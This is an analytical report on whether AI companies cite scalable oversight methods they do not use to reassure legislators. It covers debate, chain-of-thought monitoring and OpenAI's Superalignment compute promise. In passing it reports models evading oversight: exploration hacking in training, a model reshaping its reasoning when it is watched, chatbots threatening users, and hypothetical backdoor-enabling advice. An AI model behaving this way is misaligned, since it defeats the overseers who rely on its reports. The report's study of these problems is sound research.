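# Oversight research as reassurance to lawmakers: do AI developers cite safety methods they do not use?

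## What is scalable oversight, and what counts as safety-washing?

Scalable oversight is research into ways for people to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish this research and describe it to legislators and regulators who are deciding how strictly to govern AI. Critics charge that the companies reassure lawmakers by citing methods they may not use, which helps the companies keep setting their own safety rules. This is often called safety-washing, which means presenting work or conduct as doing more for safety than it does. Whether the charge is fair depends on what the methods are, how far each is used in practice, and what is meant by safety-washing, since writers have used the word in several senses.

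### Why human feedback runs out

Developers commonly train chatbots with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure rewards whichever answer looks better to the rater, which may not be the better answer when the rater can't tell good work from bad. The rater might be judging a summary of a book they have not read, or several thousand lines of code with one subtle flaw. Careless mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons, but mistakes that raters share do not. If raters regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training pushes the model towards confident wrong answers.

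In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the work of the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Pfau (2025) said that developers usually get round the problem by training models on tasks that come with an automatic check, such as code that must pass a set of tests. They then use the models on tasks that have no such check and "sort of hope that it works out". Pfau judged existing methods inadequate for scalable oversight, even for models that do not deceive their supervisors.

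Researchers need a way to test the supervision of systems more capable than people before such systems exist. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) offered an experimental design. Researchers choose tasks on which human specialists succeed, but non-specialists working alone and current AI systems both fail. The non-specialists then attempt the tasks with an AI system's help, and researchers use the specialists' knowledge to check the answers. Anthropic tried this on two question-answering tests: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, here under a time limit. Participants who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided. Anthropic called the chat set-up a trivial baseline and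 did not claim to have solved scalable oversight, but it took the result as an encouraging sign that researchers could study the problem with the models of the day.

### Five methods

The methods that come up most often in this debate differ in what they leave for a person to do.

- In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The hope is that a judge who could not find a flaw alone will recognise it once the opponent points it out.
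- Constitutional AI is Anthropic's name for AI feedback that follows written principles. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers in the light of the principles, and later an AI model takes the human rater's place in picking the better of two answers. People write the principles but no longer judge each answer.
- With AI-written critiques, one model lists the faults it finds in another model's output, and a person reads the list before giving a verdict. The person still decides, though a critic that misses a bug or invents one can lead the decision astray.
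- In work on weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers train a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels and measure how far it surpasses that supervisor. The weak model stands in for people and the strong one for a future system beyond them; how well that stand-in works is a matter of dispute.
- In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another model checks the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts or answers. The check is only as good as the match between that reasoning and whatever actually drives the model's behaviour.

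When a company tells a committee that its models are under human oversight, the phrase could mean that someone reads every verdict or that someone wrote a list of principles months earlier.

### Agenda, demonstration, deployment, effectiveness

A reader of a sentence such as "we are developing ways to supervise advanced AI" also can't tell how far along the method is. A research agenda is a list of unsolved problems with a plan for working on them. A demonstration is a published result showing that a method works under stated test conditions. Deployment means routine use of the method in training or supervising models that a developer sells or runs internally. Evidence of effectiveness shows that the deployed method catches or prevents the failures it is meant to address. Each of these can exist without the next. Policy discussions often conflate them, and the oversight method known as debate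 shows how large the gaps between them can be.

AISI's agenda for debate takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use. In Pfau's account, the main claim is that a model is safe to use on some range of problems, and two other claims support it. The theoretical claim is that the rules of the debate lead the debaters to answer honestly at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy. The empirical claim is that training has brought the model to that equilibrium.

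Both were open problems in April 2025. The theory is threatened by obfuscated arguments, in which a debater builds a case so tangled that nobody can find the flaw without great effort. Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind was leading work on a new protocol that changes which debater must break a claim into smaller ones, and Pfau hoped it would avoid this problem, given some assumptions about how stable the arguments are. The difficulty for the empirical claim is exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain behaviour during training, so training cannot change that behaviour. Pfau wanted training methods that come with evidence that this isn't happening, and said researchers were still far from having them.

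A demonstration of debate is much easier to produce. In a typical experiment, two models argue over a text that the judge cannot read, and the researchers count how often the judge chooses the right answer. A high score is evidence that arguments can help a badly informed judge. But the experiment tests only questions with known answers and a judge from whom the researchers withheld the text, so it does not prove either claim in the safety case.

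Pfau asked his audience to imagine a company that repeatedly consults a model during its research, both for advice and for help writing code. Each answer might pass inspection, while the answers together steer the company away from a promising line of work or leave openings in the code for a later backdoor. Evidence that debate worked in deployment would therefore have to cover patterns across many answers, because accuracy on separate questions, which the experiments measure, would not be enough.

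Chain-of-thought monitoring is further along. Developers have relied on it for years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The article also describes OpenAI's reported results for GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026. On one internal test of computer use, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with Astra. But in tests of the ability to evade oversight, Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and the model changed its explanations when it recognised that it was being observed. OpenAI added that Astra still struggles to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. These are OpenAI's measurements of its own product. If they are accurate, evidence for a monitoring method can go out of date with the next model, and a model can behave well on one test while being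 harder to monitor on another.

### Where the word comes from

The term "safety-washing" is modelled on greenwashing, the practice of making a company or product look less harmful to the environment than it is. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, opens with the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Scholl wrote that Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on advertising it, but warned that the figures seem to come from a book hostile to the company. He expected the same of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. As the field drew money and attention, more people would have reason to present their projects as friendlier to alignment than they were. His example was a start-up that was training models to operate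 every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

Scholl proposed the word "safety-washing" but may not have been the first to use it. A reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using it in 2018. That community also had an older term, "ethics-washing". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, applies the older term to cases where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint".

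*Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) brought the idea to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good using evidence and argument, on 13 January 2023, half a year after Scholl. Lizka Vaintrob's post lists several tactics a company can use. It can focus on whichever approach to safety is convenient, use "safety" to mean other qualities that people want in an AI system, or spread misleading accounts of how serious the risks are. Vaintrob argues that safety-washing both deceives readers and gives a company less reason to pay for real safety work, because it already gets credit for safety through marketing.

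By the end of that year, the term had entered arguments about government policy. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, applied it to the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park that November. The piece singled out OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, arguing that techniques for making a model's output more acceptable have little to do with safety engineering as the nuclear and aviation industries practise it. It also argued that more reliable software is not necessarily safer, because harm arises from how a system interacts with people and other machines. This accusation is much broader than Scholl's. If it is right, even a method that a company uses daily and describes accurately could amount to safety-washing, because the whole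 approach would be misconceived.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave "safety-washing" its narrowest meaning and the only one that comes with a measurement. They asked whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety in fact track general ability. They collected 26 chat models' scores on a dozen benchmarks of general capability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put them on a common scale. They then extracted the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's position along it as its capabilities score. Finally, they computed how closely the models' ranking by that score agreed with their ranking on a safety benchmark.

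Two tests that developers use to measure alignment with human preferences correlated highly with general capabilities. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions that a language model grades, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues counted only values below 40% as low. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its "alignment" score rise and announce progress on safety without having done anything specifically for safety. This finding is about the benchmarks and does not establish that any named company made such an announcement in bad faith. Ren and colleagues, who published their paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, also cautioned that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

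Their main institution, the Center for AI Safety, has since made an accusation of the older, broader kind. In a statement of 18 November 2026, which Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* describes, it accused Anthropic of using a reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while stepping back from earlier commitments. The accusation is clearly related to safety-washing even without that word, but a complaint about broken promises needs quite different evidence from one about benchmark scores.

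### Does it take intent?

People disagree about whether safety-washing has to be deliberate. Some say it does, because the word is an accusation about motives. On this view, a researcher who sincerely believes in a method that turns out to be useless has done poor research, and it is simpler to assume that they are mistaken than that they are helping to mislead the public. Many researchers at AI companies took up the work because they feared what AI might do, which makes deliberate deception even less likely.

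The opposing view is that conscious schemes are rare in any industry, even in greenwashing. With billions of dollars at stake, people find sincere reasons to believe what suits their employer, so their errors tend to favor the employer without anyone planning it. Scholl takes a position between the two. He thought the most central cases of greenwashing involve deception, but allowed that people who earnestly care put up some of the hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels. Even Ren and colleagues are inconsistent about intent. In their abstract they describe capability gains being "misrepresented" as safety advances, which suggests someone is to blame, but in their introduction they describe techniques being "misconstrued" as safety research, which could be an honest mistake.

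Safety-washing, as this report defines it, does not require intent to deceive. A legislator who drops a safeguard because of a method that nobody uses is equally misinformed whether the witness was cynical or sincere. Intent would also be hard to establish, since testimony, submissions and technical reports record what a company said and sometimes what it did, but rarely what its staff privately believed. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 safety documents from three AI companies and found responsibility spread across companies, users and governments while accountability stayed unclear. That finding is about the documents' language, so it holds whatever their writers intended. One drawback of this definition is that "safety-washing" sounds like an accusation of dishonesty in ordinary speech, which it is not here.

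A stronger objection to the word is that there is no agreed way to measure whether a company has chosen the right approach to AI safety, as there is for its carbon emissions. People can then use the term to attack anyone who favours a different approach, and AlgoSoc's use of it comes close to that. The remedy is to ask about something that outsiders can check without first settling which approach is right.

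### The four-part test

For that purpose this reference uses a test of its own, which comes from no statute and none of the writers above. The charge that a developer reassured lawmakers with research it does not use holds in full when four things are true of the same claim:

1. The developer cited the research to a public body, such as a legislature, a regulator or a ministry.
2. It did so in support of lighter rules, which includes asking for no rules at all or for rules that the developer writes and applies itself.
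3. The method was not in use in the way the citation implied.
4. The audience relied on the citation in deciding what to do.

The following invented case meets some parts of the safety-washing charge but not others. Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill that would require AI developers to admit outside auditors before each release, with fines for refusal. A company called Tarn Systems sends the committee a written comment asking it to drop the audits. The comment cites Tarn's published experiment with AI-written critiques and says that its reviewers use such critiques on every model it sells. An independent inspector later confirms that the reviewers use the critiques as the comment said. The committee keeps the audits for reasons unrelated to Tarn's experiment. Tarn cited research to a public body in support of lighter rules, but the method was in use as implied and nobody relied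 on the citation, so the charge fails. The inspector's finding does not show whether the critiques catch enough flaws to replace an auditor, which is a separate question about effectiveness.

Small changes to the story would change the verdict. If the inspector had found that Tarn used critiques only on a research prototype, the comment would have misled the committee about the models on sale. Three of the four parts would then hold, and the comment would count as a failed attempt at reassurance. If the committee had also struck out the audits and quoted the experiment in its report, all four would hold. The case is hardest to judge if the committee strikes out the audits without giving reasons. Legislators may have relied on the comment, in a private meeting or in one member's own thinking, but the public record could not prove it, so the fourth part should be judged "not shown" rather than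 "false".

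## How do critics say safety research can hold off regulation?

Safety research can affect a law most simply through a misleading sentence in a comment letter. Several critics argue more broadly that such research can weaken the demand for binding requirements even when companies describe it accurately and use it every day. Some say that it makes self-governance look scientific or gives legislators a reason to wait. Others say that it leaves regulators dependent on the companies' own experts, or that companies adopt oversight methods to improve their products and then take credit for caution. These arguments rest on different facts, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

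### From dodging a law to shaping it

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, build on a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003, when file-sharing networks such as Napster were undermining copyright. Wu described two ways to reduce a law's burden on the people it binds. Avoidance means making the law harder to apply without changing it, as the designers of those networks did through how they built their software. Change means securing a more favourable law, which Wu expected to happen chiefly through lobbying.

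AI and advertising companies supply newer cases of avoidance. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to use encrypted records to match online advertisements with purchases in shops. Google said that neither it nor its partners could see each other's identifiable customer data, and privacy laws generally apply only to data that identifies someone. Yew and Judge go further than Wu by counting technical work as a means of change too. They discuss open model releases, evaluations (tests of a model's abilities and possible dangers) and alignment techniques. They compare the practice to backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled fire to stop a larger one.

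Their fullest argument concerns evaluations, which several companies tie to voluntary commitments. If a test finds that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, the company promises to add certain safeguards. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Companies describe evaluations as rigorous, so a promise that depends on their results looks dependable.
2. Companies also describe the science of evaluation as "nascent", so a detailed law looks premature.
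3. An immature science needs more research. Companies pay for much of it, and each new result makes evaluations look more rigorous.
4. Voluntary commitments therefore seem sufficient for the time being, and nothing in the reasoning fixes when that time ends.

Anthropic has written that its evaluations give "strong evidence" about a model's skill, and OpenAI has called its own "science-backed", yet both have told public bodies that the science was young. These views are compatible, because a test can be good enough to trigger a precaution inside a company and still be too crude to write into a statute that will last ten years. The pattern is suspicious only when a company uses a test to justify releasing a model and then rejects the same test as the basis of a legal duty. A developer could rebut the critics' argument by asking for binding requirements based on today's tests, or by saying in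 advance what result would make the science mature enough for law and then keeping to that standard.

Wu's example also differs from Yew and Judge's. File-sharing software directly made copyright harder to enforce, whereas an evaluation or an oversight experiment affects a bill only if someone cites it and a legislator believes them. That is ordinary lobbying, which Wu had already described. Their extension of his argument is still useful because it draws attention to what lobbyists can cite, but it needs proof of persuasion, and Yew and Judge mostly offer examples of companies trying to persuade. In one example that does end in legislation, Google asked the European Union to exclude open-source software from its AI Act, and the final Act exempts open-source systems unless they fall into its high-risk or certain other regulated categories. But that exemption concerns how companies release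 models and has little to do with how people supervise them.

Their claims about alignment, the part closest to scalable oversight, are much narrower. They discuss Constitutional AI and OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which also reduce the need for people to judge answers. They worry that praise for AI systems that supervise other AI systems draws attention away from the many workers who still label data and test models. They also worry that automated safety testing may leave no identifiable person to hold responsible when something goes wrong. Neither worry is a claim that developers cite oversight research to get lighter rules. The closest they come is reporting that the European Parliament's archive unit wrote that Constitutional AI "ensures" that a model follows its rules. If that report is accurate, a public body overstated what the method can do, but an archive unit's description of a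 system is very different from a decision by legislators to drop a safeguard.

Yew and Judge say they do not claim the techniques are ineffective. A method may protect people and help a company resist regulation at the same time. This makes their position fairer to the researchers, but it also means that experiments showing a method works could not count against their position.

### The earlier argument about ethics

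Part of this reasoning comes from an older dispute over AI ethics research. *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, published in The Intercept in 2019, accused technology companies of promoting that research to avoid enforceable limits on their products. Its author, Rodrigo Ochigame, had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. Ochigame described three possibilities for any technology: no regulation, moderate regulation that calls for technical adjustments without much harm to profits, and regulation that restricts or bans its use. In Ochigame's account, companies tend to accept the first two but not the third.

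Facial recognition shows how research could affect whether lawmakers restrict a technology or only require fixes. In 2019 San Francisco and three other cities passed bans, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias, which came from fairness research. Critics argue that companies fund work on technical fixes, that this work presents the problem as one a fix can solve, and that legislators who accept this view will choose to require fixes rather than restrict the technology. The argument would be weaker if company-funded researchers often recommended bans and kept their funding.

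Ochigame's other main example is weaker. The Partnership on AI, which five large technology companies founded in 2016, prepared a statement on a California bill that expanded the use of software to assess whether defendants should stay in jail before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues objected that the draft treated bias in the software as a technical problem, although their research had led them to oppose the software altogether. The final version added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a meek concession, and an easy one because none of the Partnership's major companies sold such tools. But if they sold none, the episode is poor evidence that they were protecting their sales.

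The people who do the research may be sincere. Ochigame believed this of Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist who helped found the study of algorithmic fairness while at Microsoft. By her account, she had long cared about discriminatory advertising, and managers encouraged the work because a new advertising system "free of regulatory problems" would be worth money. Her sincerity does not rebut an argument about what managers choose to fund, but it does count against stronger accusations. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, for example, said in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) that companies paid for academic ethics research to create an illusion of action and stall real regulation. Proving that this was their purpose would take something like internal memos or testimony from former managers.

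Critics can also go too far. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agreed that companies were using the word "ethics" to support deregulation and self-regulation, but objected that their opponents had begun to treat moral philosophy itself as a cover for bad conduct, as if it consisted of company ethics boards. Critics of oversight research could easily make the same mistake. If a lobbyist exaggerates a debate experiment at a hearing, that has no bearing on whether debate works, and a future regulator may badly need a method that works.

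### Waiting for the evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that industries facing regulation have repeatedly used demands for more evidence to postpone it. They printed three passages with the subjects blanked out and invited readers to guess which was which. The first came from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, which advised the US Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The second was a 1990 argument against action on climate change, and the third was from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a Californian AI bill. Similar wording proves little by itself. The demand was unreasonable for tobacco because strong evidence already existed, and it is disputed whether such evidence exists for AI.

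Their main argument, which doesn't depend on the comparison, starts from the premise that companies hold much of the relevant information and disclose it selectively. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. The second premise is that some harms are hard to measure or have never happened before, so a good record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded. If both premises are right, the evidence will stay incomplete until a law requires companies to produce it, so a legislature that waits for complete evidence before passing any law will wait indefinitely.

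For Casper and colleagues, whether weak evidence justifies delay depends on the kind of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI systems, while process regulation governs how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban but is a poor reason to delay a reporting requirement, because the reports would supply the missing evidence. Their fifteen proposals include government registration of the largest models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

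This distinction gives outsiders a way to test a developer that asks for more evidence. If it wants the evidence, it should support duties to register models and report incidents even while it opposes restrictions. Supporting those duties would weaken the accusation of delay, and opposing them as well as the restrictions would strengthen it. The test is imperfect because a company might resist reporting duties for fear that its reports will be used in court or lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded people to pass them, and that a democracy should not protect itself from its own knowledge. They add that major developers have already publicly promised to do the most burdensome things on the list. A company may still prefer a promise to a legal duty because it can withdraw the promise.

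Casper and colleagues quote members of Congress, California's governor, an investor and several academics asking for evidence, and they warn against treating them all alike. They also found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to companies that the article did not disclose. That is a serious lapse, though it doesn't make the article's reasoning wrong. Oversight research becomes part of this argument when someone suggests that lawmakers wait for its results. A legislator who hears that scientists are working on how to supervise advanced AI may reasonably ask why the law should come first, and Casper and colleagues would answer that some laws help the scientists.

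### Who counts as an expert

Research on supervising the most capable models requires access to those models, and the companies that build them decide who gets it. A regulator with no laboratory of its own must rely on what the companies report. Critics argue that this reliance could easily lead regulators to let the same companies decide what counts as safe enough, so that the eventual rules resemble what the companies already do.

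Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the most detailed case for that last step in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises the technology industry. Their paper is about military AI, but they expect military standards to influence civilian ones. They start with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped invent risk analysis. Starr separated measuring a risk, which is a job for engineers, from deciding how much risk to accept, which in a democracy is up to the public and its representatives. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies now do both. Starr did not keep the two entirely separate himself, since he recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, but others could refuse his recommendation.

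Khlaaf and Myers West use the term "safety revisionism" for AI companies' practice of keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing its meaning. In engineering, the limit on risk is set before the safety case is written. Google DeepMind's safety framework describes setting a target on the basis of a safety case, so the same safety case helps set the target and judge whether the system meets it. Traditional limits are also numerical. For example, a protective system at the highest of four standard levels may fail in at most 0.01% of the cases in which it is needed. The AI companies' claims that Khlaaf and Myers West examined, such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", included no number and did not define catastrophe. Officials who recognize the engineering terms may assume that the companies apply the usual engineering standards.

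A developer could answer that nobody can calculate such a failure rate for a chatbot with thousands of uses. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that this is difficult, but argue that safety only has meaning for a specific use, so a general-purpose model with no defined use cannot have a safety case. If they are right, even a successful oversight method would provide only one piece of evidence about one application.

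Publication is a better defence against the charge that companies make regulators dependent on them. Once a company publishes an oversight method, a university can test it, a competitor can adopt it and a regulator can require it. Secrecy would make regulators far more dependent. But outsiders can't repeat the work on a model they can't access, and they see only the results the company chose to publish. Government institutes are supposed to fill this gap. Yew and Judge point out that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models, often does not reveal its findings or whether companies acted on them. They fear that such institutes will end up reassuring the public about a private system of safety, and compare the arrangement to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the banks whose bonds they rated.

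The best measurement of who supplies regulators with evidence gives this argument only limited support. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 requests about AI from US federal agencies and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the business rate. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, they should have cited more. Businesses also did not stand out for citing their own work. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 organisations, which included universities and civil society groups.

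One result does fit the critics' account. When businesses cited research articles by their own staff, 75 of the 117 citations (64%) were to preprints, which have not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues present this as a lead for further study. Their data also have limits. "Business" covers every kind of company that commented, not only AI developers. Companies publish much of their safety research on their own websites, and the study may have counted it as websites rather than research. The study also left out private meetings and congressional testimony, where officials are more likely to depend on a company's word.

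The claim that industry overwhelms regulators with research looks doubtful, at least for written comments. It could still be true of scalable oversight, where few outsiders can experiment on the latest models. A regulator would provide evidence against this narrower claim by testing an oversight method on a company's newest model, publishing a result the company disliked and acting on it.

### Methods that also improve the product

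A company that trains a model with AI feedback spends less on human raters. Yew and Judge note that hardly anyone disputes this gain in efficiency. More generally, if scalable oversight succeeds, the company can train models to do harder work and sell that work. The company would have reason to adopt the method even if it cared nothing about safety, so a legislator can learn little from adoption about how the company will behave when safety costs money.

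A version of the first step appears in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers. Its author wanted developers to keep to tasks that people feel able to judge unaided, and hoped for broad agreement against building anything like an "AI CEO". To someone with that aim, scalable oversight looks mostly like capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more able. The author later added that circularity was the bigger problem. If people rely on an AI assistant to check that a model is safe, that assistant must be safe too, and nobody has yet shown how to build the first safe one. The post does not discuss regulation, so applying its argument to what lawmakers should infer from adoption goes beyond what the author wrote.

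One commenter replied that the danger came from training ever larger models, whatever tasks they were given. This commenter thought giving up on better human supervision would make matters worse, because a model that learns only from signals in the outside world may learn to manipulate them. Another agreed with the author and argued that companies would pursue such methods without help from safety researchers as soon as the methods looked practical. A third said that nearly all machine learning safety research, including the kind the author preferred, advances capabilities a little.

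A profitable method is not less safe for being profitable. But developers and the public both want models that do what people ask, so using a method that serves this goal can't reveal whose interests the company is serving. The finding by Ren and colleagues that larger models tend to score higher on supposed tests of alignment raises a similar problem for benchmarks. A developer would give more informative evidence by keeping a method that delays releases, raises costs or makes a product less popular. The post on scalable oversight suggests one. A company could refuse to deploy a system unless people working alone and people working with AI assistance both judged it safe. Requiring a second approval adds expense and can only hold a product back, so adopting and obeying this rule would be real evidence of restraint.

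The dual-use argument is also hard to combine with the charge that companies cite methods they do not use. If an oversight method improves products, companies have a strong incentive to use it, so their claims to use it are more likely to be true. A critic who makes both arguments about the same method has to explain why a company would forgo the profit from using it.

### Can the charge be proved wrong?

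Defenders of the companies complain more generally that critics would fault them whatever they did. If a company opposes a law, critics say it is using research to improve its reputation while it fights regulation. If it supports the law, they call this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Ochigame comes close to making both accusations, since large companies may prefer a mild law to none because they can afford compliance staff that smaller rivals cannot. Even support for a strict law could then look like an attempt to shut out competitors.

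The complaint is partly right. Yew and Judge mostly write that technologies "can" serve to resist regulation. That claim is nearly impossible to refute, but it establishes very little, because one instance makes it true and a legislator still doesn't know whether a particular bill is another instance. On capture, Tran and colleagues repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule which matches an industry's wishes does not by itself show that the industry captured the regulator. The rule may have been a good one, or other groups may have wanted it too.

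But a company can oppose one bill and support another for the same reason. If it uses safety research to keep the cost of regulation low, it should favour the less costly of any two bills that have a real chance of passing. That prediction fails if the company backs the costlier bill and the cost falls on it at least as heavily as on its rivals. Critics can make their claim testable by stating in advance which bills they mean and which outcome would change their view.

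Reliance is harder to establish. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no change to the binding text, and Love suggests that agencies cite comments partly to protect their rules in court. An official report that quotes a company's experiment is therefore weaker proof of reliance than it seems, and the four-part test should require a change in the rule as well as a quotation. However, this stricter test would miss a legislator who never reads a comment letter but votes against a bill out of a vague sense that the experts have the problem under control, which is the kind of influence these critics fear most.

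## What did OpenAI tell governments about its Superalignment programme, and what followed?

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a large share of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It repeated the promise that October in a document for the British government's AI summit. It broke up the research team in May 2024 and defended the promise to five US senators that July. Most of these statements were in writing, so outsiders can compare what OpenAI told public bodies with what reporters later learned about the team.

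### The announcement

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment research, and Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, announced the programme in *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023. They wrote that OpenAI had no way to steer or control a superintelligent AI, one much smarter than people, and that such a system could arrive within the decade. They said training with human feedback would fail because people could not reliably supervise such a system. They would lead a new team, called Superalignment, that would try to solve the core technical problems within four years.

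Leike and Sutskever planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then to run it on vast amounts of computing power. To train this automated researcher, they would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, and study how models apply what people teach them to tasks people can't supervise. They would check the result by automating the search for bad behaviour and for problems in the model's internal workings. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their techniques caught the worst cases. This was a research agenda, and they did not present any of the methods as ready. They wrote that a solution would have to include evidence that convinced other researchers.

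The promise of compute set the announcement apart from an ordinary research plan, because a chip running alignment experiments can't train or run a product at the same time. Leike and Sutskever stated the promise twice. Near the top, they wrote that OpenAI was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, they wrote that the 20% was for solving superintelligence alignment over the next four years. There they called the new team their main bet in basic research but expected "many teams to contribute".

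Others soon dropped some of these qualifications. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) kept the words "to date" but also quoted a post in which Leike left them out, writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The South China Morning Post also left them out, so a reader could take the four years as the period in which OpenAI would acquire the compute. Shapira wrote in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* that 20% of OpenAI's compute would go to the Superalignment team itself. These differences seemed trivial in 2023 but mattered once people asked whether OpenAI had kept its word.

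### The update for the British summit

On 26 October 2023, shortly before the summit at Bletchley Park, OpenAI (2023) published *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an update for the summit on voluntary commitments it had made in July. Much of it described existing practice, such as how outside experts had tested whether GPT-4 could help with weapons and how OpenAI looked for misuse after a release. It also described a Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules OpenAI was still writing for measuring and responding to dangerous capabilities.

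In a part on research priorities, OpenAI wrote that its current alignment techniques "will not work for superintelligence". It had set a goal of solving this problem within four years by investing in the Superalignment team, and it planned to dedicate 20% of the compute it "had secured by June 2023" to this effort. The date is more exact than in the July announcement, but the promise is weaker, because "are dedicating" had become "plan to dedicate". OpenAI left out the remark about many teams contributing, and the surrounding sentences are about the Superalignment team and its goal. A British official who read only this document would probably have concluded that the compute was for that team.

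The passage is odd as reassurance, because in it OpenAI volunteers that its methods are going to fail. But an alarming problem can make a well-funded plan more impressive. Officials learn that the danger is real, and that some of the people who understand it best have four years and a fifth of a large stock of compute to deal with it.

OpenAI made a stronger claim elsewhere in the update. It listed the Superalignment team among its "existing efforts" to reduce risk, and wrote that these efforts contributed to the safety of new systems "both before and after deployment". The team was less than four months old, and its founders had described its work as additional to OpenAI's work on current models. Someone reading quickly could have concluded that Superalignment was already making products safer, although OpenAI described the team's subject in the same passage as the alignment of superintelligent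 systems.

### How the team ended

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt soon brought him back. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work. The rest of the team carried on and published its experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation in December. On 17 May 2024, days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, Leike resigned in public, writing in a post that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported the post, along with news from Bloomberg that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into broader research.

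Four days later, the business magazine Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a much fuller account that drew on about six unnamed people who knew the team's work. They said the team's compute never came close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's flex requests. One of them said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

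These sources are anonymous, and some may have had a grievance. But they had a reason to hide their names, because OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements that let it take back their equity if they criticised it. (Altman said he had not known of this provision and OpenAI had never enforced it.) Leike made a milder version of the complaint under his own name, writing that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Team members would also know directly whether their requests had been refused, so their account deserves more weight than gossip about the leadership's motives.

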